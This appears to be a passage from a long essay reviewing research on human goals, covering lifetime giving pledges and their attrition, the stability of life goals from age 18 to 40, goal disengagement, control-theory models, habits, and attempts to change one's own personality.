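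People often need commitment from one another. A child needs parents who won't leave when something more interesting comes along, and few people would want to marry someone who promised to stay only as long as that looked like the best option. But these examples don't show that everyone needs to be committed to a career or a cause. A person who avoids both can still keep a promise to turn up on Friday.

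Calhoun's distinction also makes long careers harder to interpret. Two doctors may each practise for thirty years, one because she is committed to medicine and the other because medicine looked better than the alternatives every year. We could tell them apart only if an attractive alternative came up or they went through a bad stretch.

### A pledge for life

Giving What We Can, a charity that promotes effective giving, asks people to give at least 10% of their income to highly effective charities for the rest of their lives. One version of its pledge, quoted in a comment on *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization*, has blanks for the dates and the amount and directs the money to "whichever organisations can most effectively use it to improve the lives of others".

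The pledge is partly a promise and partly a resolution. A pledger publicly undertakes to do something specific, but most of the people who benefit don't know her and can't release her. The pledge supports her standing goal of improving other people's lives. It fixes how much she gives but leaves her free to change charities whenever she learns of a better one. Nothing in it commits her to keeping the goal itself. She might also sign because she fears becoming less generous and wants to protect that goal, but we can't tell this from her signature alone.

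Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, estimated how long pledgers keep recording donations with the charity. He grouped them by years since pledging and fitted a curve to about ten years of data:

*P(t) = 27.8 + (59.4 − 27.8) × (1 − 0.48)ᵗ*

*P(t)* is the percentage recording any donation *t* years after the first year. It starts at 59%, falls to about 44% after one year, 36% after two and 29% after five, then levels off just below 28%. Among recent pledgers who still recorded a donation, the average stayed at about $8,500 a year.

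A curve that drops quickly and then flattens suggests that pledgers differ a good deal in how likely they are to stop. If everyone had the same chance of stopping each year, the percentage still giving would keep falling towards zero. Instead, a minority seem to settle into giving, although Whitfield warns that the percentage could drop again after the years his data cover.

The charity doesn't require pledgers to report their donations, so those with none on record may still have given. One commenter on *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization* wrote that she had kept her pledge for ten years and barely reported. Whitfield surveyed people with no recorded donations in 2023 to find out whether they had given. Only about 10% replied, and 28 of those 48 people said they had. He then followed up with a sample of 50 people who hadn't replied. Six gave a figure for their donations to highly effective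 charities, and all six figures were zero. Two others said they had given, but their answers weren't precise enough to count.

If those six were typical, only about 5% of the people with no recorded donations gave anything in 2023. About 65% of those who had pledged before that year had no recorded donations, so roughly 40% of pledgers would have given to highly effective charities. This estimate rests on only six answers. The other pledgers had not necessarily abandoned the pledge. Most of those who answered the follow-up said that they meant to give later or had no income, and a pledge to give 10% of income doesn't require a donation from someone with no income.

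Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, released in June 2026, reports in its summary that pledgers drop out faster than the charity had estimated, though those who stay give more over time. It also reports much higher retention among people who took a temporary trial pledge before the 10% pledge. The trial may have helped them form the habit, or it may have deterred people who would have dropped out later from taking the full pledge. The people who best kept a lifelong commitment had started with something closer to Calhoun's provisional plan.

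## What goals do people report, and how long do they keep them?

Giving What We Can could estimate how many people kept its pledge because they had all pledged much the same thing and the charity recorded their donations. Most goals leave no such record, so psychologists usually have to ask people what they are pursuing, and have used several methods to do so.

### Projects, strivings and lists

In Brian Little's method, people list their personal projects, which he defined as sets of related acts, extending over time, through which a person means to bring about or maintain some state of affairs. Marta's list might include passing pharmacology, keeping fit by running and getting her father to his appointments, so the method covers activities as well as outcome goals.

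In *Striving for the Sacred*, the psychologist Robert Emmons (2005) asks instead about "personal strivings", the things a person is typically trying to do. Marta might say she tries to be patient with her father, or to avoid looking stupid in front of consultants. She could act on either for years and in many settings, so strivings are closer to standing goals than most projects are.

Other researchers give people a ready-made list of life goals, such as having children or helping others in need, and ask how important each one is. These lists usually cover six to eight areas of life (Buchinger, 2023, *Life Goals Across Adulthood and Old Age*), but a study that asked older women open-ended questions about the selves they hoped or feared to become found 24 kinds of answer. A list makes it easy to compare thousands of people, but it favours goals that society expects them to have.

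Milyavskaya and colleagues tested how much the wording of the instructions affects the goals people report. They gave 285 undergraduates a blank sheet and one of three instructions: Little's definition of personal projects, a common definition of personal goals, or a simple request to write down the goals they were currently pursuing. The students listed 7.5 goals on average. Those given Little's definition listed more (8.9, against 6.6 and 7.0 in the other two groups) and expected their goals to be easier.

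The wording made no difference to how specific the goals were. The students mostly reported fairly specific goals, with an average of 3.2 on a scale from 1 (very specific) to 7 (very broad). But about three-quarters of the variation was measurement error or differences between goals on the same student's list, so one student could easily have listed both an essay and a career. The instructions also asked what the students were pursuing at the time, and someone with a lifelong aim that needed no attention that week might not have thought to list it.

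Six weeks later, the students who answered a follow-up survey had attained about 14% of their goals. That figure is rough, because 58% of the students didn't answer and the university closed for the COVID-19 pandemic during the follow-up. It is also weak evidence of how long people keep goals, because an unattained goal could be long-term, stalled or dropped.

### The same people at 18 and 40

*Stability and Change in Personality Traits and Major Life Goals* (Atherton et al., 2020) reports a much longer study, which began in 1992 with 508 new students at the University of California, Berkeley. In their first week, the students rated 23 to 25 life goals from 1 (not important to me) to 5 (very important to me). They rated the goals five more times during college and once more at about age 40, when 251 took part.

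The main measure was rank-order stability, the correlation between people's scores at two times. A high correlation means that people who cared more than their peers about a goal at 18 tended to still do so at 40. The average was .49 for life goals, compared with .55 for the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. Both figures are corrected for measurement error, so correlations between the raw ratings would be lower.

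| Kind of goal | An item from the list | Correlation, 18 to 40 | Change in average rating, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | Participating in religious activities | .63 | −.19 |
| Family and relationships | Having children | .58 | −.13 |
| Aesthetic | Being an accomplished musician | .57 | −.38 |
| Political | Becoming a community leader | .46 | −.40 |
| Social | Helping others in need | .44 | −.08 |
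| Hedonistic | Having fun | .41 | −.14 |
| Economic | Having a high-status career | .36 | −.16 |

The table doesn't show that activities lasted longer than outcomes. The religious items describe activities and were the most stable, but having fun, which is also an activity that can't be completed, is near the bottom.

Goals seem to have shifted faster in college than afterwards. The average correlation was .63 over the four years of college and .55 over the next 18 years. If a person's goals at 40 depended only on her goals at 22, the correlation between 18 and 40 would be about .35, the product of these two figures. The actual correlation was .49, so something in what people cared about at 18 seems to have lasted, or come back, even where their ratings at 22 didn't show it. Economic goals are the exception. The same multiplication gives .33, close to the actual .36, so knowing how much someone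 wanted money and status at 18 adds little to predicting her ambition at 40 if we already know what she wanted at 22. With 251 people, though, differences between single kinds of goal are uncertain.

Average importance fell for every kind of goal. The study estimated that religious goals became less important for 63% of people and hedonistic goals for 100%, with the other kinds in between. The figure for hedonistic goals was 100% because the estimated rate of decline barely differed between people, but that decline was gentle. People whose ratings fell on one goal tended, if anything, to lower their ratings on others too, so they generally weren't replacing old goals with new ones.

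Atherton and her colleagues suggest that people prune their goals as they learn how little time they have. People may also have achieved some goals, or passed the age at which they could. These explanations have different implications for whether people manage their own goals. A woman who decides at 35 to stop trying for a political career has revised a goal, but one who rates marriage lower at 40 because she has been happily married for ten years may not have.

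All the participants had been students at one selective university, and half of the original group was missing by the end. Those who stayed had rated family and political goals slightly lower at 18 than those who left. The list also omitted some common goals, such as having good friends.

### Shorter studies

The Berkeley students' life goals correlated at .70 to .89 over a single year of college. Oliver Lüdtke and colleagues, cited by Atherton, used a different list of goals and found lower correlations of .40 to .64 over two years, compared with .65 to .75 for personality traits. In *Nature and Nurture of the Interplay*, a 2010 study of middle-aged twins, Bleidorn, Kandler and colleagues also found that goals were slightly less stable than traits.

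There is little evidence that broader aims last longer than particular life goals. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* uses German panel data and reports correlations of .54 to .67 between measurements of openness to change, a broad value, taken about three and a half years apart. The Berkeley life goals had similar correlations over four years.

The largest body of evidence comes from schools and universities. Scherrer, Jalynskij and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Change in Academic Achievement Goals*, combined 93 studies of 54,736 students. Achievement goals are what students try to do in their studies, such as master the material or outperform their classmates. The average stability of these goals was .51, which the researchers consider roughly similar to that of personality traits. Stability was higher among older students and lower over longer intervals.

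Achievement goals probably change a good deal faster than life goals, even though their stability figures are similar (.51 and .49). The .51 comes from school and university studies, which cover much shorter periods than the Berkeley study's 22 years. *Stability of Individuals' Definitions of Success* describes earlier research in which college students' goal orientations were less stable than their Big Five personality traits, both over a semester and over four years.

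Major life events don't necessarily change people's goals. *Stability and change in major life goals during the transition to parenthood* compared 248 parents with 294 people in relationships without children, and found that goals were highly stable in both groups. Individuals also mostly kept their goals in the same order of importance. However, the study covered only a year, and according to Buchinger, people may change their priorities long before or after a birth. In another German study, *Stable goals despite economic strain*, young adults who wanted a family didn't give up that goal for work or self-fulfilment during the recession that began in 2008.

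### What a correlation of .49 means for one person

Suppose Marta is in the top half of her year at 18 for how much she cares about helping others. If scores at both ages follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, her chance of still being in the top half at 40 is

*P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π*

With the average correlation of .49, arcsin(*r*) is about 0.512 radians. Dividing by π gives 0.163, and adding 0.5 gives 0.663. A student who starts in the top half at 18 therefore has about a 66% chance of being there 22 years later. If scores at 18 didn't predict later scores, her chance would be 50%.

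The formula gives 62% for economic goals and 72% for religious ones, so many people change places even on the most stable goals in the study. Someone in the top fifth for a goal at 18 has about a 43% chance of being in the top fifth at 40, compared with 20% if rankings were random. Atherton and her colleagues call this consistency "remarkable", which is fair for a questionnaire answered two decades apart, though most people in the top fifth at 18 are no longer in it at 40.

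The correlation compares Marta with other people. If everyone's rating fell by one point, the correlation would still be perfect, although everyone would care less than before. It also doesn't show which of her own goals she puts first. She could stay in the top half of the group for helping others even if family became more important to her than helping others. To find out whether Marta has kept a goal, we would also need to know how her rating of it changed and how it compared with her ratings of her other goals.

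### Importance is not commitment

People can rate a goal as important without doing anything to pursue it. Marta can give 5 out of 5 to being an accomplished musician without owning an instrument, and 5 to everything else on the list as well. As Atherton and her colleagues point out, a person can find any number of goals important, but effort she spends on one isn't available for another. In some research, effort towards goals rises with age even though ratings of importance fall. Commitment requires more than a high rating, such as being determined to reach the goal or willing to keep trying for a long time. It is a separate question whether people's broad goals direct what they do from day to day.

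People also rate goals as important when they have nothing left to pursue. Buchinger and two colleagues analysed data from up to 52,052 adults in a German household panel between 1992 and 2016. To measure priorities, they compared each rating with the same person's average across nine goals. Having children was among the most important goals at almost every age, including after people had had children or were too old to have them. Schmidtz's distinction fits a 70-year-old who rates having children as very important, because she still values it but is presumably no longer pursuing it.

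No item on the Berkeley list is plainly about goals, though "having a career" comes close. Kate might have given it a 5 as a teenager because she wanted to find a career, and another 5 at 40, as a surgeon, because she was glad to have one. Her score would be stable even though her goal about goals, finding a career, had ended years earlier. A stable score on a question about goals in general could mislead in the same way.

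Open questions would let people mention goals about their goals, but researchers would have to look for them in the answers. For example, Buchinger writes that she took her doctoral post to fill the time until she found a "meta-goal", one large goal that would give her life direction. Looking for it was a goal about goals, and it turned into a dissertation on life goals. If she had been given a list of goals to rate, she could have reported the large goal once she had it, but she would have had no obvious place to report the search.

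### Letting a goal go

Psychologists who study how people change their goals distinguish goal disengagement (letting go of a goal) from re-engagement (taking up a new or modified one). They also measure flexibility, a general readiness to adjust one's goals to circumstances. In 2025, *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* combined 1,421 effect sizes from 235 studies on these topics.

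People seem to give up a goal mainly when it is going badly. Disengagement was more common among people in an "action crisis", in which setbacks accumulate and a person wavers between carrying on and giving up (a correlation of .36 across seven studies). Feeling bad in general didn't predict disengagement. Re-engagement was more common among optimists (.41) and people in good spirits (.37).

People who gave up goals more readily had somewhat less stress, anxiety and depression, but no greater well-being. Those who took up new goals more readily had both less distress and greater well-being.

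| | Well-being | Distress and other ill-being |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | −.03 (not significant) | −.12 |
| Re-engagement | .26 | −.21 |
| Flexibility | .33 | −.27 |

These correlations are modest. One of −.12 accounts for less than 2% of the differences between people. The researchers judged most of the individual studies to be good but rated the overall evidence as low to moderate. Only about 36% of the studies were experiments or followed people over time, results varied widely, and there were signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. Most of the effects came from questionnaires about how people usually respond when they can't reach a goal, and people who feel well may simply remember themselves as good at moving on.

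Buchinger compared parents with similar people who had no children. Childless people who, at ages 18 to 30, had put a high priority on having children had worse mental health and well-being in midlife. Those who came to rate the goal as less important did better. Parents who had put a high priority on career success when young also had lower well-being. On the whole, though, parents and childless people fared much the same over time.

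It is often unclear which goal a person has given up. Someone who switches from running to walking has dropped one way to exercise, and someone who stops exercising and goes on a diet may still be trying to lose weight. Both have given up a narrow goal and kept a broader one. The meta-analysis also describes a person who stops looking for a partner and spends years on self-improvement without ever quite giving up on finding one. A questionnaire in the fifth year might record that goal as abandoned when the person had only set it aside.

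As with the boredom Millgram describes, people can respond to a failing goal in these ways without having a goal about goals. Flexibility comes closest to such a goal in this research, but it is a disposition, and people can be flexible without trying to be.

### Holding on too long

Many people stick with a goal for too long, such as by staying in a slow queue while the next one moves or finishing a race on an injured leg. The usual explanation is the sunk-cost effect, in which people carry on because they have already spent time or money they can't get back. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (2025), argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because people also cling to goals they have invested nothing in.

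Their evidence includes an experiment by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz in which adults and children chose between two goals to pursue later. Some learned what each goal would require before they chose, and others only afterwards. Those who learned afterwards tended to keep their choice, although they hadn't yet done anything towards it.

In a study by Eleanor Holton and colleagues, people worked towards a chosen goal while the value of that goal and of the alternatives kept changing. Sometimes they would have done better to switch. As they got closer to the goal, they paid less attention to the alternatives, and the most committed people were the worst at reporting what the screen had shown about those alternatives. They still noticed when their own goal lost value. A drop in its value was more likely to make them give up than an equal rise in the value of an alternative.

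Holton and colleagues suggest that this stubbornness can help in three ways. It saves thought, since someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can move on to working out where to buy the pasta, and her housemate can pick some up on the way home. It protects her from temptation when she passes a takeaway that evening, which is similar to the philosopher Richard Holton's argument for not reconsidering a resolution. It also gives her a definite goal when her real reasons are too vague to guide her, as trying to win does for Nguyen's striving players.

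If these explanations are right, sticking to a goal should help most when there are many alternatives, when learning about them takes a lot of effort, or when temptation is likely. It should help least when the original reasons for the goal no longer apply and the person hasn't noticed. The review does not establish whether people adjust how firmly they stick to goals to suit these conditions. A person may also persist too long with one thing and give up too soon on another. In one study, people who scored high on apathy were slower to stop a course of action when they should have, which suggests that they had trouble changing course as well as getting started.

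These experiments used short, artificial tasks, unlike a career. But they suggest another way that a goal can become very stable. A doctor might practise for thirty years without being committed to medicine in Calhoun's sense, because she stopped noticing the alternatives once she had started. Her questionnaire answers at 18 and 40 would look as steady as a committed doctor's, even though she never aimed to keep her goal.

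## Do higher-level goals direct what people do each day?

A doctor might rate helping others as very important at 18 and again at 40, yet spend most days in between exactly as she would have if she hadn't cared about it. A broad goal directs what a person does only if something connects it to particular actions. Psychologists have proposed several such connections, some much looser than others.

### Loops above loops

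The most explicit proposal comes from the American control theorist William Powers, who thought that people work rather like thermostats. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a setting and turns on the heating if the room is too cold. Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, describe the same loop in a person. She perceives some quantity *p* and compares it with a reference value *r*, which is how much of it she wants. The difference, *r − p*, drives her behaviour, and her behaviour changes what she perceives next. Outside events, which they call disturbances, change it too. Once the loop has settled,

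*p = (G × r + d) / (1 + G)*

Here *d* is the change a disturbance would make if she didn't respond to it, and *G* is the loop gain, or how strongly she corrects an error. Suppose Marta wants to run at 10 km/h into a headwind that would slow her by 2 km/h if she made no extra effort. With a gain of 9 she runs at 8.8 km/h, and with a gain of 99 she runs at 9.88 km/h. She only has to notice that she is going more slowly than she wants and push harder, without measuring the wind or planning for it.

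Powers thought Marta's reference value of 10 km/h came from another loop above. Each level acts by setting the reference value for the level below, and only the lowest level moves muscles. At the top level, Marta wants to be healthy, but she gets out of breath on the hospital stairs. To close that gap, she sets a goal of running on weekday mornings. At six she notices she is still in bed, which doesn't match that goal, so she puts on her shoes and goes out. As she runs, her target pace sets how her legs should move, and the lowest loops adjust the tension in her muscles. When the road goes uphill, her muscles work harder, but her goal of being healthy stays the same.

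The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier applied this model to motivation. In *Goals and Behavior* (2012), they treat "reference value" and "goal" as interchangeable for most purposes. Their hierarchy has nine levels, while Powers and colleagues tentatively propose eleven. *Theory Integration for Lifestyle Behavior Change in the Digital Age* uses three for everyday health: improving one's health, walking 10,000 steps a day and taking a particular walk.

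Marta's top-level goal is to be healthy, and she sets a goal to run only as a way to get there. So the fact that every level in this model sets goals for the one below doesn't mean that everyone has goals about goals.

### When a lower goal fails

If Marta hurts her knee and can't run, she is still less fit than she wants to be. Under the model, she should therefore look for another way to get fitter, such as swimming. Watkins (2011), in *Dysregulation in level of goal and action identification across psychological disorders*, gives the example of someone who is stuck on a poem. If she thinks her goal is to be creative, she can play music instead.

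Two higher goals can also require incompatible things of a lower one. If Marta needs a forty-minute run to be healthy but needs the same time for revision to be a good doctor, she may run for twenty minutes and fall short of both goals. On Powers's account, both gaps then persist, and her efforts toward each goal may work harder against the other. Persistent error in something basic, such as body temperature or food intake, sets off what he calls reorganisation, in which the person's control systems change at random until the error shrinks. People can acquire new goals this way without aiming to change their goals.

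Powers and colleagues also describe how to find out what someone is controlling by disturbing it and seeing whether she resists. Researchers who suspected that beavers build dams partly to silence running water played the sound through a loudspeaker, and the beavers piled mud on the loudspeaker. Marta's goals could be tested in a similar way if a physiotherapist banned her from running. If she takes up swimming, her running probably served her health, but if she sits at home and misses the early mornings, she may have valued running itself.

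The best evidence for the model concerns simple behaviour. In one computer task, a person used a mouse to follow a moving target for a minute. Her distance from the target averaged about 10% of its range of movement, but a model of the loop reproduced her mouse movements to within 3.6%, so it captured some of her errors too. In another, people trace a rectangle on a screen without noticing that the program has been altered so that their hand moves in a circle. Rats that had to press a lever for all their food ate 20 to 25 grams a day whether each gram took 20 presses or 1,000, which meant pressing at least 400 times a day in the first case and 20,000 in the second.

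Those results fit a loop that controls what the animal or person perceives, but they provide little evidence about whether a goal such as being healthy sits several loops higher. *Perceptual Control Theory* itself calls the top levels tentative. The model also doesn't require people to consult their highest goals all the time. Watkins explains that, according to control theorists, the highest level in operation is the one a person is attending to, and people often carry out a familiar plan with little or no reference to higher levels. Marta could think about her health on Sunday, decide to run all week and not think about her health again until the next Sunday.

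### Hommel's patchwork of criteria

Hommel doubts that people have an orderly hierarchy of goals, and warns that observers may be reading goals into behaviour. He borrows a thought experiment from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, who imagined simple vehicles with light sensors wired to their motors. Some would seem to seek the light and others to flee it, though nothing inside them represented a goal.

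Hommel argues that something simpler than a hierarchy of goals can explain why people anticipate the results of their actions, notice errors, and behave differently in the same situation depending on, for example, whether they are hungry. In one set of experiments on anticipation, movements made a picture of a face appear, and brain areas for faces became active before people moved. In Hommel's account, people store links between movements and their effects, which he calls "event files". At any moment various criteria are active, and the person does whatever best matches them.

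The criteria can come from unrelated sources. In Hommel's example, someone who is hungry and wants company invites friends to dinner. Hommel sees little point in asking whether she had two goals or one. Marta's run might likewise satisfy a wish for fresh air, a wish to see the friend she runs with and a vague concern about her heart, without any one of these determining what she does.

Hommel's account and the hierarchy lead to different predictions about what Marta will do after her knee injury. If a health goal directs her behavior, she should replace running with other exercise. On Hommel's account, her choice depends on which criteria happen to be strongest. She might swim, but she might also meet her friend for breakfast, which would do nothing for her heart.

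Much of Hommel's evidence comes from laboratory tasks that take a second or two. For instance, when people reach for one target, other possible targets still influence them after their hand has started to move. That supports his view that several goals compete while a person acts, but it doesn't rule out steadier influences over a month. Hommel himself suggests that some criteria become part of how a person sees herself, so they stay active whenever she is aware of herself. If Marta thinks of herself as a healthy person, health may influence many of her choices for years, even though it competes with everything else she wants.

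### Purpose or movement

When Marta locks her front door, she could describe the act by its mechanics, as turning a key, or by its purpose, as keeping her flat secure. According to the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner's action identification theory, as Watkins summarises it, people tend to think of the purpose when both descriptions are available, but switch to the mechanics when the act becomes difficult.

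In an experiment that Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues published in 1984, people drank coffee from either an ordinary cup or a heavy, unwieldy one. Those with the unwieldy cup were more likely to describe what they had done as swallowing or lifting a cup to their lips. They were also more open to a new explanation of why they were drinking coffee. The experimenters suggested to some people that coffee drinkers seek stimulation and to others that they avoid it. When people could then adjust the volume of some music, those who had used the unwieldy cup tended to turn it up if they had heard the first suggestion and down if they had heard the second.

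So a person's idea of what she is doing can affect what she does next, but the coffee drinkers picked up the purpose of seeking or avoiding stimulation only after they had started drinking. If someone asks Marta at the end of a difficult run why she runs, she may adopt whatever reason the question suggests.

The level at which people think of an act also seems to affect how they carry it out. Hommel cites handwriting studies in which people moved with practice from controlling single strokes to controlling letters and then words. This fits the idea that a skilled person can attend to a higher level while the lower ones run automatically. But Vallacher and Wegner's highest level is still the purpose of a particular act, such as "keeping the flat secure", which is much narrower than an aim that organises a life.

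Watkins thinks healthy people shift between thinking about why they are doing something and how to do it, as circumstances require. Thinking about why helps them stick to long-term goals and find alternatives when one approach fails, while thinking about how helps with new or difficult tasks. He also reviews evidence that people with depression tend to think about bad events in abstract terms. If Marta misses a run, asking whether she set her alarm is more useful than asking what kind of person she is.

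### What people do out of habit

By her third year of running, Marta may lace her shoes when the alarm goes off without first deciding to run. Psychologists call this a habit if she has repeated the act in the same setting so often that the setting alone is enough to prompt it.

For *How habitual is everyday life?* (2025), Rebar, Vincent and colleagues asked 105 adults in Britain and Australia what they were doing, six times a day for a week. The researchers distinguished starting something out of habit from carrying it out by habit. For example, someone might leave the house automatically but still have to think about the route. People started 65% of their behaviours out of habit, carried out 88% by habit, and had intended 76%.

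*Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?* (McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) uses 3,755 responses from what appears to be the same group of people. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they had decided to do something "automatically" and "without thinking". The average was 4.34, just above the midpoint of 4, so the share of actions that counts as habitual depends a good deal on the cutoff. They reported acting slightly more out of habit when they were sleepier than usual, but sleepiness accounted for only 2% of the variation.

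According to the University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by "autopilot", not choice, finds new study* (2025), 46% of behaviours were both intended and started by habit. The other shares below follow from that figure and the study's totals. The ranges are there because the news site Silicon Canals gives a slightly different breakdown.

| | Intended | Not intended |
|---|---|---|
| Started out of habit | 46% | 17–19% |
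| Not started out of habit | 30% | 5–7% |

The university suggests that people form habits that support their goals and often disrupt habits that don't. That may be true, but the 46% overlap between habit and intention isn't evidence for it, because we would expect about 49% (65% of 76%) if the two were unrelated. People had intended a little over 70% of the actions they started out of habit, compared with more than 80% of the rest. Habits mostly matched intentions in this study because people intended most of what they did.

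It is also unclear how much "intended" covers. Silicon Canals reports that people were asked whether they had a plan or a goal to do an activity. Someone eating lunch could truthfully say yes without having a broader aim for lunch. She might also say yes because she had once meant to eat at noon every day, even if she hadn't thought about it since. The 76% figure therefore sets no useful lower limit on how often people act to serve a higher-level goal.

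People's own explanations don't settle this either. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* reports an experiment on helping with 809 adults and a study of everyday coffee drinking among 112 American students. The strength of people's habits predicted what they did at least as well as inner states such as mood, but people explained their behaviour mainly by their inner states. The studies show that people can overlook a habit when they explain what they did, but not that they also exaggerate the influence of their goals, because moods aren't goals. If Vallacher and Wegner are right, Marta will also find it easiest to describe her run by its purpose once running has become easy and familiar, which is when she is most likely to be running out of habit.

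Intentions may still influence what people do. Hagger, Hamilton and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Habit and Intention on Behavior*, combined 267 studies and found that habit and intention each predicted behaviour independently of the other. Habit was a better predictor of simple acts that people can repeat often in a stable setting than of other acts. The researchers found no corresponding drop in how well intention predicted the simple acts.

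A habit can serve a goal without the person thinking about the goal. Marta decided to run because she wanted to be healthy, and she repeated the decision until it became automatic. Her goal explains why she has the habit, but no longer explains why she got up this morning. One way to find out whether she still has the goal is to remove the cue. If she moves to a flat where her alarm no longer prompts her to run, and she makes a point of finding a new route, she probably still had the goal. If she stops running, she may have lost the goal earlier and kept running out of habit.

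### Do broad goals help?

Hundreds of studies in goal-setting theory have found that people do better with specific, challenging goals than with vague ones. For example, someone who aims to lose ten pounds in two months should lose more than someone who aims to lose weight. Höchli, Brügger and Messner (2018), in *How Focusing on Superordinate Goals Motivates Broad, Long-Term Goal Pursuit*, point out that these studies mostly concern a single task. Losing ten pounds once doesn't solve a lifelong problem with weight, and the specific goal doesn't specify what to do next.

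They argue that a superordinate goal such as being healthy can fill this gap for three reasons. People connect it with the kind of person they want to be, which makes it important to them. It has no end date, so people can keep pursuing it after they reach one target. It also covers many situations, so someone who can't run can still eat well or get more sleep. They recommend combining broad goals with narrow ones, because a broad goal doesn't specify what to do on a given day, whereas narrow goals do, and they make success seem possible.

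The cited evidence is mixed in quality. In one study, people who thought about why vitamins mattered to them took more vitamins over the next two weeks than people who didn't. In another, fundraisers raised more money for up to a month after reading about how their work helped others. But the people they read about may have moved them without changing any goal about what sort of person to be. In a third study, people primed with goals such as protecting nature gave more weight to environmental factors when choosing a television. Hommel notes that psychologists have disputed whether some findings on priming can be repeated.

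Höchli, Gadient-Brügger and Messner (2020), in *Making New Year's Resolutions that Stick*, tested whether focusing on a broad goal and a narrow one together helps people keep their resolutions. They argue that the combination contributes to success, especially in the long run. The most useful comparison here is between people with both kinds of goal and people with only narrow ones, since it isolates what the broad goal adds. But asking people to focus on a broad goal tests whether it can help them, not how often they would have thought of it by themselves.

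In *Immediate Rewards Predict Adherence to Long-Term Goals* (2017), Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach asked people how much they enjoyed pursuing their New Year's resolutions and about the delayed benefits, such as better health. Enjoyment predicted whether people were still keeping their resolutions, but delayed benefits did not. They found a similar pattern in single sessions of studying or exercise, even though people said they studied and exercised mainly for the delayed benefits.

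This is weaker evidence than it looks against the view that being healthy keeps Marta running. Nearly everyone who resolves to exercise thinks health is important, so their ratings of it hardly vary and can't predict who will give up, whereas enjoyment varies much more. Being healthy could be the reason all these people took up exercise, while enjoyment determined which of them continued. People who keep exercising also get fitter and may enjoy it more for that reason, so continuing could be the cause of the enjoyment.

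The two sets of findings are compatible if broad goals mainly affect what people take up and enjoyment affects what they keep doing. In that case, whatever New Year's resolution she made, someone who runs mostly because she enjoys it is pursuing an activity in roughly the sense that interests Setiya and Kauppinen.

### Salamon on being strategic

Anna Salamon, who writes about rationality, thinks people's goals guide them much less than they suppose (*Humans are not automatically strategic*, 2010). Her example is a man who wants only to become a great comedian and decides to improve by watching reruns of an old cartoon. She thinks people make such choices because most ways of pursuing a goal are ineffective, just as an eight-year-old fails a calculus test because most possible answers are wrong. She doesn't think a special explanation, such as a fear of success, is needed.

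She grants that people have goals in a limited sense, but writes that "we mostly just do things." People tell stories about what they are aiming for, look for activities that suit the role they see themselves in, and sometimes feel glad or disappointed at the result. But they don't automatically ask what they are trying to achieve or how they could tell whether they had achieved it. They don't gather information about what works, or test different methods and concentrate on the best. They also don't check that they really want the goal.

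She gives familiar examples, such as people who spend years training for a career "to make money" without spending a few hours comparing salaries, and people who type all day but never learn to use more than two fingers. But she offers no measurements, and she is guessing when she estimates that perhaps 5% of people could see the point of her list once someone explained it.

In Powers's terms, the comedian has a reference value but is hardly checking how funny he is. Without feedback from audiences, he can't adjust what he does, however much he wants to succeed. The coffee experiment suggests that he may not notice because he can describe watching cartoons as "becoming a better comedian", and the description fits well enough to satisfy him.

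The habit studies support Salamon's claim that people often act without deliberating, but they don't support the stronger claim that goals have little to do with what people do. People in Rebar's study had intended about three-quarters of what they were doing. People can also have a goal but pursue it badly. A student who revises by rereading her notes is probably wasting time, but she would stop if the exam were cancelled, so her goal directs her to some extent.

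Salamon's list also sets a high standard. Marta would get little benefit from comparing ways to brush her teeth, and someone who reviewed all her goals every day would have little time to pursue them. Salamon is more convincing about major choices that people rarely revisit, such as a career, where a few hours of checking could save years. Of the items on her list, checking whether a goal is really one's own comes closest to having a goal about goals. If she is right that people seldom do this without prompting, few are likely to have such a goal directing what they do each day.

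A follow-up from May 2026, *Humans are not automatically strategic: "inner work" edition*, mentions people who say they want to get fit but choose only activities that are fun and sociable. By Salamon's standard they are choosing badly, but if Woolley and Fishbach are right, they may be more likely to keep exercising through the year.

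## Do people try to change or protect their own goals?

A woman who wants to get fit but hates running can look for an exercise she already enjoys, or she can try to start liking running. If she tries to change what she likes, she has a goal about her own wants as well as one about fitness. People might also try to keep their wants as they are, for example by making it expensive to give in to temptation later. Such attempts are the most direct evidence available that people have goals about their goals, but only if people are trying to change or protect a goal rather than something else about themselves.

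### Personality change as a goal for the year

In a study from *Integrating Personality Theories and Self-Determination Theory* (Moore, 2023), 1,468 university students each wrote down three goals for the academic year. About 20% named a change to their own personality, and such changes made up roughly 6% of all goals.

Many more people say they would like to change when researchers ask them directly. *You can't always get what you want*, by Lücke, Quintus and colleagues, cites several studies in which most adults wanted to change at least some of their Big Five traits. Moore intended his method to separate goals that people have set themselves from passive wishes. The gap between "most" and one in five suggests that people often wish to change without making it a goal, although some students may have had such a goal but no room to list a fourth.

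The students reported more progress on these goals than on their other goals, especially when they had set them because they valued the change rather than out of guilt or pressure. But they judged their own progress, and a student who has been trying to be more outgoing may feel that she is even if her friends see no change.

*Who in the world is trying to change their personality traits* (2021) found that students in many countries most often said they were trying to become more emotionally stable (30%), more conscientious (20%), more extraverted (16%) and more agreeable (14%). Marta can describe becoming calmer before exams, or tidier with her notes, without mentioning any goal, and she may want both mainly to pass pharmacology. Becoming more agreeable is closer to a goal about goals, because a kinder person wants different things for other people. So most of the 20% in Moore's study were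 probably not trying to change their goals, but that figure may also leave out a student who meant to spend the year finding a vocation.

### Is wanting to change enough?

People who want to change a trait tend to change a little over a few months. *Change Goals Robustly Predict Trait Growth* (2020) pooled 12 studies of 2,238 people. Over 16 weeks, people who strongly wanted to be more extraverted or emotionally stable gained about 0.16 standard deviations more on those traits than people with an average desire to change. For agreeableness and openness, the difference was about 0.05. A gain of 0.16 would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 56th percentile.

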